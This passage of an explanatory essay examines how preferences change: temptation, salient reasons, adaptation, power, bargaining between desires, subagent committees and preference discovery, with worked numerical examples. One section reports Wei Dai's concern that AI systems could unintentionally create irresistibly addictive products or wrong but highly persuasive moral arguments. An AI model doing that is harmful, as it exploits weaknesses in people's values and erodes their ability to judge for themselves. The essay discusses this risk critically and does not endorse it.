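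Economists before Gul and Pesendorfer mostly described such a person as having one set of preferences in the morning and another at lunchtime. Gul and Pesendorfer emphasise that her preferences don't change in their model. If resisting temptation is so hard that she always gives in, she still acts just like someone whose preferences change at noon. But whether taking the hamburger off the menu is good for her depends on which description is right. If she has two selves with different preferences, removing it helps the morning self and hurts the lunchtime self. If she has stable preferences and suffers from temptation, removing it makes her better off.

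An observer can test the theory by watching which menus people choose. Someone without temptations would never pay to have fewer options, but the diner would. Gul and Pesendorfer also assume that if she prefers menu A to menu B, the combined menu is no better than A and no worse than B. This assumption would fail if temptations added up, so that two cakes were harder to resist than either alone. They acknowledge this possibility but rule it out to keep the model close to standard theory.

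The reversal seems to be real, but a convex cost of self-control may not be its cause. Borah and Garg (2021) give the example of a customer who goes without cola when the only size is 300 ml, but buys that size when a 750 ml one is also available. They describe this pattern, known as the compromise effect, as common and reported in experiments. Noor and Takeoka (2015), in *Menu-dependent self-control*, suggest instead that the presence of a strong temptation weakens self-control. The customer might also infer from the large cup that 300 ml is a modest amount, in which case temptation would not explain the choice.

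A less obvious application is to choices between lotteries. In experiments, people tend to prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80 per cent chance of $4,000, but also prefer a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of $3,000. The second pair is the first with every probability divided by four, so an agent who maximises expected utility would choose the same way in both. Suppose a person considers the $4,000 gamble better by 0.2, but the certain money tempts her by 1. Resisting that temptation lowers her utility by 1²/4 = 0.25, more than the 0.2 she would gain, so she takes the certain money. When the probabilities are divided by four, the gamble's advantage falls to 0.05 and the temptation to 0.25. Resisting now lowers her utility by only about 0.016, so she gambles. Noor and Takeoka caution that these results don't yet establish convex costs of self-control as the explanation, and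 that further experiments are necessary.

### Different reasons coming to mind

New options can also draw an agent's attention to features of the old ones that she had been ignoring. *Where do preferences come from?* (Dietrich and List, 2010) bases an agent's preferences on whichever properties of the options motivate her at the time, which it calls motivationally salient. Her preferences can change when a property becomes or stops being salient. *A reason-based theory of rational choice* (Dietrich and List, 2013) adds a "weighing relation", which ranks combinations of reasons. This ranking can stay fixed while the reasons that motivate her vary.

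Suppose Ruth is choosing between two shirts. One is cheap, but children sewed it. The other costs more, but it is well made and adults sewed it. She gives a shirt 3 points for a low price, 2 for good quality and −6 for child labour. On a busy afternoon she thinks only about price and quality, so she prefers the cheap shirt by 3 points to 2. The next week the shop adds a third shirt, which is expensive and badly made but has a large label that reads "No child labour". The label reminds her how the cheap shirt was made, and she lowers that shirt's score to −3. The labelled shirt scores 0, so she buys the well-made one, which still scores 2.

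Unlike the tea drinker, who learned something new, Ruth knew about the children all along. Similarly, a wine drinker may know for years that some wines are more acidic than others before acidity begins to affect what he orders.

Ruth's utility function changed when she noticed the label if it ranks shirts, but stayed the same if it ranks bundles of properties. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz compares the model with multi-attribute utility theory, a standard method in applied decision analysis that also assigns utilities to combinations of properties. If every property counted all the time, as in a simple version of that method, the new shirt could not have affected Ruth's choice between the old ones. Dietrich and List instead allow the properties that count to vary.

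This flexibility exposes the model to the same objection as the thesis of fixed tastes, because an economist could attribute any change in behaviour to a property that had just come to mind. The model becomes testable if the researcher has separate evidence of what the agent was attending to. If the model is right, Ruth will go back to the cheap shirt when the label is gone and she again thinks only of price and quality. If she still refuses it, the afternoon's reminder has changed something besides her attention.

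*Reason-based choice and context-dependence* (Dietrich and List, 2016) distinguishes cases like Ruth's from those in which the agent cares about a property of the context itself. The polite guest always cares about not taking the largest apple, but which apple is largest depends on what else is on the tray. His choices of apples and Ruth's choices of shirts both violate consistency rules, but his motivating reasons stay the same while hers change.

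### Wants that adjust to what is available

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. If we take the fable literally, he has only changed his belief about how the grapes taste. But people can also stop wanting something they can't have while still knowing what it is like. This is called an adaptive preference, and it changes the person's utility function if they really want the thing less.

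Ruth's early years may have been like this. Perhaps she cared about strangers as a student, but gradually stopped thinking that helping them mattered much because she could never afford to do it. Later, her rising income revived her desire to help. Her giving would look the same as if she had cared all along.

In *Sour Grapes*, the philosopher Jon Elster distinguishes adaptation, which happens without the person intending it, from deliberate character change, which starts from a second-order desire. For example, a runner with a ruined knee might decide that she wants to love swimming and sign up for lessons. Elster also observes that adaptation typically makes the unavailable option look worse, while someone who changes deliberately tries to make the available ones look better. If the runner begins to tell her friends that running was always boring, she is probably adapting. If she still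 thinks running is wonderful but has come to enjoy the pool, she more likely brought the change about herself.

Another check is to give the option back. If a surgeon repairs the runner's knee and her contempt for running disappears within a week, that suggests the contempt depended on her being unable to run. But a preference that lasts after the option returns could still have begun as an adaptation. The runner might still prefer swimming because years of practice have made her good at it and given her friends at the pool.

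Psychologists have looked for adaptation by asking people to rate some objects, choose between two they rated about equally, and then rate them again. If the chosen object's rating rises and the rejected one's falls, people may be adjusting their wants to fit what they now have. Chen and Risen objected in 2010 that this pattern can appear even if nobody's preferences change.

This happens because ratings are imprecise. Suppose a participant rates both a mug and a poster 5, but her true liking for each is equally likely to be 4 or 6. She chooses the one she truly likes more. Three times out of four at least one of them is a 6, so the chosen object has an average true value of 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 4 = 5.5, and the rejected one averages 4.5. If her second ratings are accurate on average, the chosen object will seem to have gained half a point and the rejected one to have lost half a point, because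 her choice reflected a preference she already had but her first ratings missed.

Researchers can measure this bias by asking a comparison group to give both sets of ratings before they choose. In the example, that group would also show a gap of one point, so only a larger gap among people who chose after the first rating and before the second would be evidence of adaptation. Researchers can also let chance decide while participants believe they are choosing, for instance between two objects they can't see. A random choice doesn't depend on what participants liked beforehand, so any remaining gap must come from their belief that they chose.

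Laws that take effect on a known date avoid the problem in another way, since the people affected by a ban don't individually choose it. If they had known about the ban for months and their attitudes became more favourable within days of its start, new information would be an unlikely explanation. But a researcher would still have to rule out that they had found the ban easier to live with than they expected, because that would be learning and their underlying tastes could be the same.

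### Power and the ring of Gyges

Power lets an agent do things that others can't easily punish. In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon tells of a shepherd who finds a ring that can make him invisible. He uses it to seduce the queen, kill the king and take the throne. Glaucon suggests that a just man with such a ring would behave no better than an unjust one, because people act justly only because they fear the consequences.

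A fixed utility function can explain the shepherd's behavior. Suppose a theft would bring 10 units of utility, and being caught would take away 50. With an even chance of being caught, the expected loss from punishment is 25, so even someone with no conscience wouldn't steal. Now suppose two people each have the ring and no longer risk punishment. One would lose 3 units to guilt and the other 30. The first gains 7 by stealing and does so, while the second would lose 20 and doesn't. Their utility functions differed before they had the ring, but the risk of punishment kept both from stealing. In these terms, Glaucon claims that nobody's guilt would outweigh the gain.

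If power corrupts, it changes a person's utility function. The second person might leave the money alone for a year, then get used to taking small things, until the guilt she would feel about stealing has shrunk from 30 units to 5 and she steals too. A historian who knew only that both ring owners ended up as thieves could not tell that one had started out honest.

Comparing rulers with ordinary citizens doesn't settle which of these happens more often, because people who want to exploit others may try harder to gain power. Experimenters can avoid this problem by measuring how much participants care about morality and then giving some of them power at random. If power mostly reveals character, participants with stronger moral commitments should behave better with it than the others do. If it corrupts, even their behaviour should get worse the longer they have it. An hour-long experiment is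 much better suited to detecting differences in character than corruption, since the corruption in the example took over a year.

The other mechanisms can also operate here. A minister who controls a large budget might take a bribe because she faces stronger temptations than she did as a clerk, or neglect the poor because she spends her days with people who never mention them. She could do either without having become crueller in the sense Glaucon had in mind.

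### Options that arrive too fast

Wei Dai, a writer on AI safety, worries about what would happen if people gained power and options much faster than in the past. He thinks even "aligned" AI systems, which try to do what their users want, might create situations so unfamiliar that people's moral development can't keep up. They might also invent things that some parts of human motivation can't resist, such as far more addictive versions of video games and social media. Dai accepts that new technology would bring some of these problems even without AI, but he expects AI to speed up invention more than it speeds up understanding of how to handle the results.

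The dessert example shows how a stronger temptation could do this without altering anyone's values. If the squared cost stays the same and the temptation of the large dessert rises from 6 to 8, having nothing leaves the diner with 10 − 16 = −6, the small dessert leaves her with 7 − 9 = −2, and the large dessert leaves her with 0. She therefore eats the large dessert, even though her considered opinion of it is still the lowest on the menu. An inventor who kept raising v could lead her to choose things she thought worthless without changing her standards.

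Dai suggests, more radically, that people's values don't settle how to judge some new options. He compares human values to machine-learning systems that work well on familiar inputs and fail on unusual ones. Engineers can construct adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make such a system go wrong. An AI that searched for whatever people want most might unintentionally find inputs on which human values fail similarly. For example, it might come up with moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive.

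One objection is that if someone wants the new thing, then she values it, and there is no further standard by which she could be wrong. Dai replies that value functions probably make sense only in a small region of possible situations and are more or less random outside it, and that it seems wrong to treat the random part as what a person really values. His reply is most convincing when a person's answers vary with trivial details, such as the order in which she hears the options. It is harder to apply to someone who wants something strange, gives the same answer every time and is glad to have it.

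Critics have also pointed out that people can reason explicitly about an unfamiliar choice instead of relying on gut reactions, and can hold back when they notice that their intuitions and arguments disagree. Explicit reasoning has served people well in environments very different from those in which humans evolved. Dai agrees that this gives some protection but notes that intuition and reasoning can err in the same direction, as when someone reasons her way to a conclusion she already wanted. Reasoning may also be too slow. If each new option takes ten years to understand and another arrives every year, people will be choosing among things they don't yet understand, however well they reason.

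## Conflicting desires and the balance they reach

Ruth's utility function determines, at any level of wealth, how much comfort is worth giving up for another unit of help. People who feel torn between two desires often seem to have no such exchange rate, but they still act. Theorists have modelled this as a sum of desires with constant weights, as a bargain between desires, and as a game that a person plays against her later selves. Of these, only the weighted sum guarantees that one fixed utility function describes the person's behaviour.

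### Constant weights

The economist John Harsanyi proposed that a group should maximise a weighted sum of its members' utility functions. If two desires take the place of the members, this gives

U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂

Ruth's original function, ln(c) + 0.5 ln(h + 20), has this form, with a weight of 1 on comfort and 0.5 on help. A sum of this kind is itself a utility function, so her choices satisfy the usual consistency rules. Her desires conflict only in the sense that money she spends on one can't be spent on the other.

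Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, studies two parties who build a machine to act for both of them. They want a Pareto optimal plan, meaning one that nobody can improve for one party without making it worse for the other. If the parties have the same beliefs, a plan is Pareto optimal exactly when it maximises a weighted sum of their expected utilities, for some pair of constant weights. This leaves open what the weights should be. Even a plan that serves only one party is Pareto optimal, and Critch points out that two nations would hardly agree to it.

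### A bargain between desires

Suppose Ruth has ten free hours a week and wants both to play the piano and to volunteer at a shelter. Each hour she spends on one of these desires yields one unit of utility for that desire. If x is the utility from the piano and y the utility from the shelter, then x + y = 10.

The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 that two bargainers should choose the deal with the largest product of gains, where each party's gain is how much more it gets than it would without a deal. If neither of Ruth's desires would get anything without a deal, she maximises x × y by spending five hours on each. The product is then 25, compared with 24 if she spends six hours on one and four on the other.

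Now suppose the shelter reorganises and an hour there does three times as much good. The possible outcomes become x + y/3 = 10, and the product is largest at x = 5 and y = 15, so Ruth still spends five hours on each. An agent who gave both desires a constant weight of 1 would spend all ten hours at the shelter, for a total of 30. Ruth's desire to help is as strong as before, but an observer who assumed that she maximised a weighted sum would conclude that her weight on helping had fallen to a third, because only then would an hour at the shelter count the same as an hour at the piano.

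Multiplying one party's utilities by three doesn't change which deal has the largest product, so a threefold improvement in what volunteering achieves affects the bargain no more than a change of units would. This is a reason to doubt that someone who cares about results would settle her conflicts this way.

The outcome also depends on what happens if there is no deal. Suppose that when Ruth doesn't plan her week, she drifts to the piano for four hours and wastes the other six. The piano desire now gets 4 even without a deal, so with the original shelter the product to maximise is (x − 4) × y. This gives seven hours at the piano and three at the shelter. Ruth's priorities have shifted, even though she doesn't like the piano any more than she did before.

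| Situation | Constant weights of 1 | Nash bargain |
|---|---|---|
| An hour of either is worth 1 | Any division is equally good | x = 5, y = 5 |
| An hour at the shelter is worth 3 | x = 0, y = 30 | x = 5, y = 15 |
| As in the first row, but x gets 4 without a deal | Any division is equally good | x = 7, y = 3 |

The fixed utility function x × y fits both of Ruth's choices when neither desire gets anything without a deal. But it doesn't fit the last row, where she has the same possible divisions as in the first row and picks a different one. A theorist could restore consistency by describing the outcomes in more detail, as with the dinner guest's apples.

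Gambles cause a further problem. Suppose Ruth has to give all ten hours to one activity. Either choice leaves one desire with nothing, so the product is 0. If she tosses a coin, each desire has an expected utility of 5 and the product is 25. The bargain therefore ranks the coin toss above both of its possible outcomes. No agent who maximises expected utility can rank them this way, since an average can't be higher than both of the values averaged.

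### A game against later selves

Many inner conflicts are about timing. Suppose someone can have a reward worth 6 now or one worth 10 later, and she counts all delayed rewards at half their value. The later reward is worth 5 to her now, so she takes the 6. If she knows she will get the same offer tomorrow, she hopes to wait for the larger reward then, because both rewards are delayed and are worth 3 and 5 to her today. But tomorrow the smaller reward will be immediate, and she will again prefer it.

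The psychiatrist George Ainslie argued that people overcome this by treating today's choice as a precedent. If today's choice predicts tomorrow's, patience on both days is worth 5 + 5 = 10, and giving in on both days is worth 6 + 3 = 9. She now has a reason to wait, although her desires and impatience are unchanged.

She has that reason only if the two choices are linked. If she would do the same thing tomorrow whatever she did today, taking the 6 now would give her 1 more in total than waiting. She would get 11 (6 + 5) rather than 10 if she would be patient tomorrow, and 9 rather than 8 if she would give in. Patience tomorrow is worth 2 more to her than giving in, so she should wait today only if this raises the chance that she will also wait tomorrow by more than 50 percentage points.

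Both habits can therefore sustain themselves. A woman who has kept her rule for years expects one lapse to ruin it, so she keeps it, and her record stays good. Another woman with the same desires has broken every rule she ever made. She expects to give in tomorrow even if she holds out today, so she gains nothing by holding out, and her next lapse confirms what she expected. Game theorists call this multiple equilibria. Each pattern is an equilibrium between desires because no self can do better by acting differently alone.

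Several things can make a person switch from one habit to the other. If today's choice affects each of the next ten days equally, ten times as much depends on it as when it affects only one, and waiting is worthwhile if it raises the chance of patience on each day by more than 5 percentage points. A stronger temptation favours giving in. If the immediate reward rises from 6 to 7, giving in on both days is worth 10.5 and patience is still worth 10, so waiting isn't worthwhile even if today's choice fully determines the next day's. People's expectations about themselves also matter. A single cigarette may convince a former smoker that he will never manage to quit, and he may go back to a packet a day without caring any less about his health.

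No fixed utility function over dated rewards describes such a person, because what she wants for Tuesday depends on whether she is choosing on Monday or Tuesday. Her behaviour also isn't a reliable guide to her desires, since the same desires and impatience can support either habit.

If a person knows which day is the last on which she will face a temptation, she has no precedent to protect that day and would give in. She would then have nothing to protect the day before, and so on back to today. Bénabou and Tirole (2004), in *Willpower and Personal Rules*, avoid this problem by assuming that people don't know how strong their own willpower is. In their model, a person later remembers what she did better than how tempted she was, so she treats her past actions as evidence about her willpower.

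She then attempts a difficult task only if she is confident enough in her willpower. Suppose seeing it through is worth 8 to her, trying and giving up is worth 3, and not trying is worth 2.5 but feels like 5 because the relief is immediate. If p is the probability she assigns to having a strong will, she tries when 8p + 3(1 − p) is at least 5, or when p is at least 40 per cent. A lapse that lowers her confidence from 45 to 35 per cent therefore stops her from trying, even though the payoffs have not changed.

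Excuses create more than one equilibrium in this model. Suppose a strong-willed writer falls ill. If she will later take any missed day as proof of weakness, she has to write while ill to keep her confidence. If she will later accept illness as an excuse, she can rest. Each interpretation is self-confirming. For example, if strong-willed people never rest, a day of rest does indicate weakness. Bénabou and Tirole use this to explain workaholics and misers, who are so afraid of appearing weak to themselves that their self-restraint does more harm than good. They look as if they value the future too highly, although in the model they are biased towards the present.

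Bénabou and Tirole describe an experiment by Kirby and Guastello (2001) that tested whether people respond to precedents. For each participant, the experimenters found two sums of money such that he preferred the smaller one today to the larger one in six days, but preferred the larger one when both were delayed by another ten days. They then told participants that the same choice would come up again in 10, 20, 30 and 40 days and that they could choose freely each time. A third switched to the larger, later sum. When they were also told that today's choice was the best indication of later ones, 46 per cent switched, though the sample was too small to show that this increase was real. When one choice settled all five occasions, 84 per cent switched.

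A binding choice would have the same strong effect in the earlier example, since five patient choices are worth 25 to the person today and five impatient ones only 18. The much lower rate under free choice suggests that many people don't expect today's patience to carry over to later choices. Bénabou and Tirole add that no study had directly tested whether people keep personal rules to protect their opinion of themselves.

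Ainslie rejects the simplification of halving every delayed reward. In *"Eyes Open" Self Control* he argues for a hyperbolic curve, on which value falls steeply at first and then more slowly. For example, a reward might be worth its amount divided by one plus the delay in days. If the larger reward arrives a day after the smaller one, today's choice is still between 6 and 5, but tomorrow's is between 3 and 3.3. Over the two days, waiting is worth 8.3 in total and not waiting is worth 9. Waiting is worth more only if today's choice also settles the next three. Ainslie accepts that, on his account, nobody can predict a unique choice from knowing a person's incentives beforehand.

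### Whether inner parties merge into one agent

Some theorists describe a person as a committee. Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, imagines one that chooses pizza and changes its order only if every member agrees. One member wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms, so whichever pizza the committee has, it won't swap it for the other. Its preferences are incomplete, meaning that it neither ranks one pizza above the other nor is indifferent between them. An indifferent agent would swap for a small bonus, but a committee member who cares only about mushrooms would still veto giving up the mushroom pizza.

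No utility function over toppings captures this behaviour, but nobody can lead the committee through a series of trades that leaves it where it started, minus a fee. *Why Subagents?* argues that a committee whose members have vetoes can represent any non-circular preferences over finitely many options, including preferences that depend on history. For example, a traveller might prefer New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. Since human behaviour also depends heavily on history, Wentworth suggested that people behave roughly like committees of utility maximisers.

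Incomplete preferences may be common. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* cites economists who find them in humans and philosophers who consider them appropriate in some circumstances. A committee can also have incomplete preferences if each member can veto a change. But Nate Soares persuaded John Wentworth that the members of such a committee have a reason to change it. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* retells their conversation. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) explain the argument using the example of two friends who share a pizza and can each veto a change.

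| Topping | Utility for David | Utility for John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni, so they may end up with mushroom even though both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. Suppose they would get mushroom 30 per cent of the time, anchovy 40 per cent and pepperoni 30 per cent. They could agree to let a lottery decide how often each gives up his veto, so that 10 percentage points move from mushroom to anchovy and another 10 from anchovy to pepperoni. They would then get mushroom 20 per cent of the time, anchovy 40 per cent and pepperoni 40 per cent, and each would gain 0.1 in expected utility.

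Wentworth and Lorell argue that such deals remain available until the pair's preferences are complete, when the two behave like one agent with one utility function. They acknowledge several gaps in the argument: negotiations could break down, the friends might disagree about which offers they will get, and the friends think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley took up this last gap in a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*. He proposed that an agent with incomplete preferences should reject a series of trades if another available series is at least as good by each of its utility functions and better by at least one. Suppose the friends have a mushroom pizza and know they can trade it for anchovy and then trade that for pepperoni. Under Thornley's rule, they won't stay with mushroom, and they don't need a contract. They can still have no preference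 between anchovy and either of the others. If they don't know the second trade is coming, they may miss out on pepperoni, but they also won't notice a loss that could lead them to change.

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, supports Thornley's side with theorems and denies that incomplete preferences force an agent into strategies that are worse by its own standards. Thornley accepts that a designer who thinks ahead could give complete preferences to an agent that doesn't think ahead, but he argues that this need not reduce the agent's losses. Suppose an agent will lose out half the time if it chooses A, and the other half if it chooses B. Its chance of losing out is then 50 per cent whether it always picks A, always picks B or picks at random.

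Another commenter objected that Thornley's rule itself gradually completes an agent's preferences, because each choice rules out some later ones. Thornley agreed but said the process might take very long or never finish. He also conceded that his agent may have no reason to keep its preferences incomplete. Critics add that an agent avoiding every such loss already behaves like a group of cooperating subagents. On this view, the remaining disagreement is partly about when to call a well-coordinated group one agent.

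Conflicting desires within one person may not be able to make binding deals at all. John and David can sign a contract and hold each other to it, but a person who promises herself to study tonight and go out tomorrow has only the fear of setting a precedent to make her keep the second part. Even committee members who can sign contracts may fail to merge, because the economists Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that parties with private information can't always make every trade that would benefit both.

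### Deals between parties with different beliefs

If two parties disagree about the facts, they can both gain by betting. In Critch's example of how this affects a shared plan, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets 30 units of utility from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice thinks the cake has a 90 per cent chance of looking red to the robot and a 10 per cent chance of looking green, while Bob thinks the reverse.

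If the robot always halves the cake, Alice and Bob each get 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. No robot that maximises a sum of their utilities with constant weights can offer both of them this much. Such a robot gives Bob everything if Alice's share of the weight is below a third, gives Alice everything if her share is above two thirds, and halves the cake in between.

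The better plan requires the weights to change. The robot multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party assigned to what the robot then observes. If the weights start equal, seeing a red cake changes their ratio to 9:1 in Alice's favour, and she gets the whole cake. Critch proves that every Pareto optimal plan must shift the parties' weights in this way, and that it must use each party's own beliefs to judge what is good for that party. If the parties had the same beliefs, both weights would change by the same factor and their ratio would stay constant.

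Suppose Ruth is torn between two outlooks. The cautious one values savings and gives a 20 per cent chance to a year of steady work, while the generous one values helping and gives it an 80 per cent chance. If the outlooks start with equal weight, one steady year shifts the weights to 20 per cent for the cautious outlook and 80 per cent for the generous one. After a second steady year, with the same predictions, the generous outlook has about 94 per cent. Ruth now gives away far more of her income, although neither outlook's utility function has changed. Critch suggests that such a shift might feel like finding the answer to a moral question.

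One fixed utility function can still describe the whole process. Critch shows that the plan is also the best one for a single agent who is unsure whether Alice or Bob has both the true beliefs and the right utility function to serve. But nothing in the world corresponds to this uncertainty, which Critch calls a fiction. The process also favors accurate predictions, which are no sign of better values. For example, if Ruth had lost her job, the same rule would have made her stingier.

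The result matters less for inner conflict if a person's desires share one set of beliefs. Ruth's wish for comfort and her wish to help, for example, both depend on what she knows about her job. The model fits better when each value comes with its own beliefs, as when someone raised in a religion and now surrounded by sceptics moves between two complete worldviews.

### Do desires behave like agents?

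All these models yield a definite course of action, but the philosopher Isaac Levi argued that people often have to act while a conflict is unresolved. For him, an option is permissible only if it is best under some weighting that the person still takes seriously. Suppose Ruth hasn't ruled out any weighting and can choose among three jobs. The first scores 10 for comfort and 0 for help, the second scores 0 and 10, and the third scores 4 for each. She may take either of the first two but not the third, because under every weighting one of the first two scores at least 5. Without coin tosses, a Nash bargain would result in the third job, because its two scores multiply to 16 and the other jobs' scores multiply to 0. If Ruth took the first job, an observer who inferred constant weights from her choice would wrongly conclude that she had decided how to weigh comfort against help.

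Other writers treat desires as rivals for influence over a person. Bob, for example, is a vegan who also wants to be a good son. These desires rarely conflict, because he doesn't think about his family when he buys groceries, and animals seldom come up when he phones his mother. But they do conflict when his parents cook chicken for Christmas. If he eats it, he feels guilty and may later give money to an animal charity. On this view, the desire that lost regains influence through his guilt.

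A simpler model, with constant weights and no struggle for power, is enough to explain Bob's donation. Suppose his utility is ln(a) + ln(f), where a is what he does for animals and f is what he does for his family. If the dinner reduces a from 4 to 2, the marginal utility of doing more for animals rises from 0.25 to 0.5, so he has twice as much reason to donate as before.

The rivalry account also predicts that long-term desires will overcome short-sighted ones over time. On the morning after a party, someone who wants to get work done has a reason to make drinking harder in future. Her desire to drink concerned only last night, so it gives her no reason to object. Yet many people go on drinking for years, perhaps because friends and advertisements keep renewing the desire, or because they have come to see themselves as people who enjoy a party, which gives them a long-term reason to drink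 as well.

The game between selves is less open to the objection that it treats desires as little people, because its players are whole people at different times, with beliefs, memories and the ability to act. They can hide information from each other, as when someone conveniently forgets a lapse. In *"Eyes Open" Self Control*, Ainslie says that his account needs neither a separate faculty of will nor parts of the brain with incompatible goals.

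The committee model can fit someone's choices without showing that there is a committee in her head, since she might also lack a preference because she has too little information or hasn't thought about it. *Why Subagents?* suggests that a complete scan of a human brain could one day show whether it contains one optimiser or several that negotiate. Wentworth thinks neither picture is complete but bets that the second is much closer to the truth.

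Behaviour could provide a test sooner. Ruth spends seven hours at the piano and three at the shelter because an unplanned week would give the piano four hours anyway. Suppose a friend agrees to lock the piano in any week Ruth hasn't planned. She can still make any plan she could make before, so the lock changes only what happens if she doesn't plan. If her desires work like bargainers, her next plan should give each activity five hours. If she maximises a sum with constant weights, she has no reason to change her plan.

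## How knowing oneself better changes motivation

So far, Ruth has known how much she enjoys the piano and how much helping means to her. Real people are often unsure of such things, and what they learn about themselves can change what they want to do. Theorists disagree about what this learning involves. Ruth may discover a taste she already had, form one when somebody asks her about it, or partly create one by how she describes it. Her utility function has clearly stayed the same only in the first case.

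### Discovering a taste

Suppose Ruth can spend her Saturday afternoons reading at home or volunteering at a shelter, which she has never tried. She knows that an afternoon of reading is worth 4 to her. She thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that volunteering would suit her. If it does, an afternoon of it is worth 10 on average; if not, it is worth 0. The expected utility of volunteering is 0.3 × 10 = 3, so she stays at home.

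A friend then persuades her to go once, and the afternoon goes well. This isn't conclusive, because a first afternoon can go well by luck. Suppose it does so for 80 per cent of the people whom volunteering suits and for 20 per cent of everyone else. The probability that it suits Ruth is now

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24/0.38 ≈ 63%

The expected utility of volunteering rises to 6.3, and she starts going every week. The work would have been worth just as much to her if she had tried it years earlier, although her friends may think she has become more caring.

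Ruth could also have decided to experiment without her friend's help. The first afternoon lowers her expected utility by 1, from 4 to 3. If it goes well, which has a 38 per cent chance, each later Saturday is worth 2.3 more than if she spent it reading. The trial therefore adds about 0.9 to the expected value of every later Saturday, so it is worthwhile only if she has at least two of them left.

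This calculation treats Ruth as unsure which of two utility functions is hers and averages over them. The average makes sense only if both functions use the same scale. If she were also unsure how much she enjoys reading, she would have no obvious unit for comparing the two functions, much as economists have no obvious unit for comparing two people's pleasure.

The economist Charles Plott generalised the idea in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), calling it the discovered preference hypothesis. Sugden (2024) explains in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* that, under this hypothesis, everyone has coherent preferences, but biases can affect their choices in unfamiliar situations. With enough experience and good enough incentives, their choices come to reflect what they really prefer.

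Even if this is right, people may never finish discovering their tastes. Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2019), in *Preference Discovery*, had 646 people play an online shopping game with bread and ten imaginary fruits. A unit of bread was always worth 65 points. Each fruit had a fixed value between 50 and 80, but players saw only a rough guess of it until they bought a unit. Each unit cost 1, and players had a budget of 3 or 6 in each round.

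Half of those who played 20 rounds tried every fruit, compared with 16 per cent of those who played 10. Players with a larger budget were also more likely to try every fruit: 36 per cent did, compared with 27 per cent of those with a smaller one. One unit of an unknown fruit took a third of the smaller budget but only a sixth of the larger. Greater wealth could change Ruth's motivations in the same way, because finding out what she likes would take a smaller share of her money.

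The players also became too pessimistic about the fruits they hadn't tried. When a fruit looked better than it was, they tried it and learned the truth, but when it looked worse than it was, they often left it alone. After 20 rounds they undervalued the untried fruits by about 15 points on average. About a third of these players had tried every fruit that looked better than bread but had missed at least one that actually was better. Someone in this position chooses consistently and has no obvious reason to experiment further, so stable choices are poor evidence that she knows her own tastes.

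The experimenters assigned the values in this game, so the game can't show that real tastes exist before people discover them. A more direct test is whether experience makes people's choices more consistent. Sugden and colleagues found that people often kept violating expected utility theory after repeating a task for real money, sometimes in a market. But Delaney and colleagues cite an experiment by van de Kuilen and Wakker (2006) in which violations became less common when people got feedback on their choices, though not when they repeated them without feedback.

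The psychologist Daniel Kahneman also objected to Plott's method, which explained sensible choices by people's preferences and used psychology only to explain their mistakes. Kahneman compared this to studying optical illusions separately from normal vision. People overestimate distances in fog because they treat blur as a sign of distance, but the same habit helps them judge distances correctly on a clear day. Sugden agrees that coherent choices need a psychological explanation too.

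### Forming a preference when asked

On the second account, people often have no definite preference until a question or a choice requires one. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 business students six products and asked whether they would buy each one at a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay. They knew that either answer might lead to a real purchase.

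| Last two digits | Cordless keyboard | Cordless trackball | Belgian chocolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth of students | $16.09 | $8.64 | $9.55 |
| Middle fifth | $29.27 | $13.45 | $12.45 |
| Highest fifth | $55.64 | $26.18 | $20.64 |

Students with high numbers were willing to pay much more, although the numbers had nothing to do with the products. Yet more than 95 per cent of students valued the keyboard above the trackball. They seem to have known which product they preferred, but not how much either was worth to them.

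Ariely and colleagues suggest that people begin with a range of acceptable prices. If a price falls within the range, they somehow make a choice, and this choice becomes a precedent for later ones. Suppose a fundraiser asks Ruth for $20 a month, and anything from $5 to $40 would have seemed reasonable to her. She agrees. When a charity that does more good with each dollar approaches her, she offers $30, because it would be odd to give it less than the first. Her gifts are now consistent with each other, but both might have been smaller if the fundraiser had asked for $10.

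This is a problem for anyone who infers values from consistent choices. Someone who remembered all her earlier choices and wanted new ones to fit them would never contradict herself, even if her first choice had been arbitrary. The students who divided tokens consistently in Andreoni and Miller's experiment might partly have been following their first answers.

A defender of discovered preferences could reply that the business students had little experience of the products. Ariely and colleagues therefore ran another experiment, in which 132 people first heard an unpleasant 30-second tone. The researchers asked some participants whether they would listen to it again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. Everyone then named the lowest payment they would accept for hearing tones of various lengths. Those who had considered 50 cents asked for 60 cents on average, compared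 with 40 cents among those who had considered 10 cents. The influence of the first price did not fade as participants heard more tones.

Later research has not always found such effects. Maniadis, Tufano and List reported that they had failed to replicate the original result, but Uri, Joe and Leif (2013) replied in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, a post on the blog Data Colada, that the new data were entirely consistent with it. *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019) describes the results on preferences as inconsistent, although arbitrary numbers reliably influence people's estimates of facts. In at least one large later sample, a random price had no effect on how much money people wanted for a bottle of wine. The threefold differences among the business students are therefore a poor guide to how much arbitrary numbers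 usually matter.

There is other evidence that questions help form preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), a paper on how AI systems shape what people want, cites work by the psychologist Paul Slovic on how people's stated preferences depend on whether they choose between options, rate them or price them. People also like a medical treatment better when they hear how many patients survive it than when they hear how many die, even if the numbers are equivalent.

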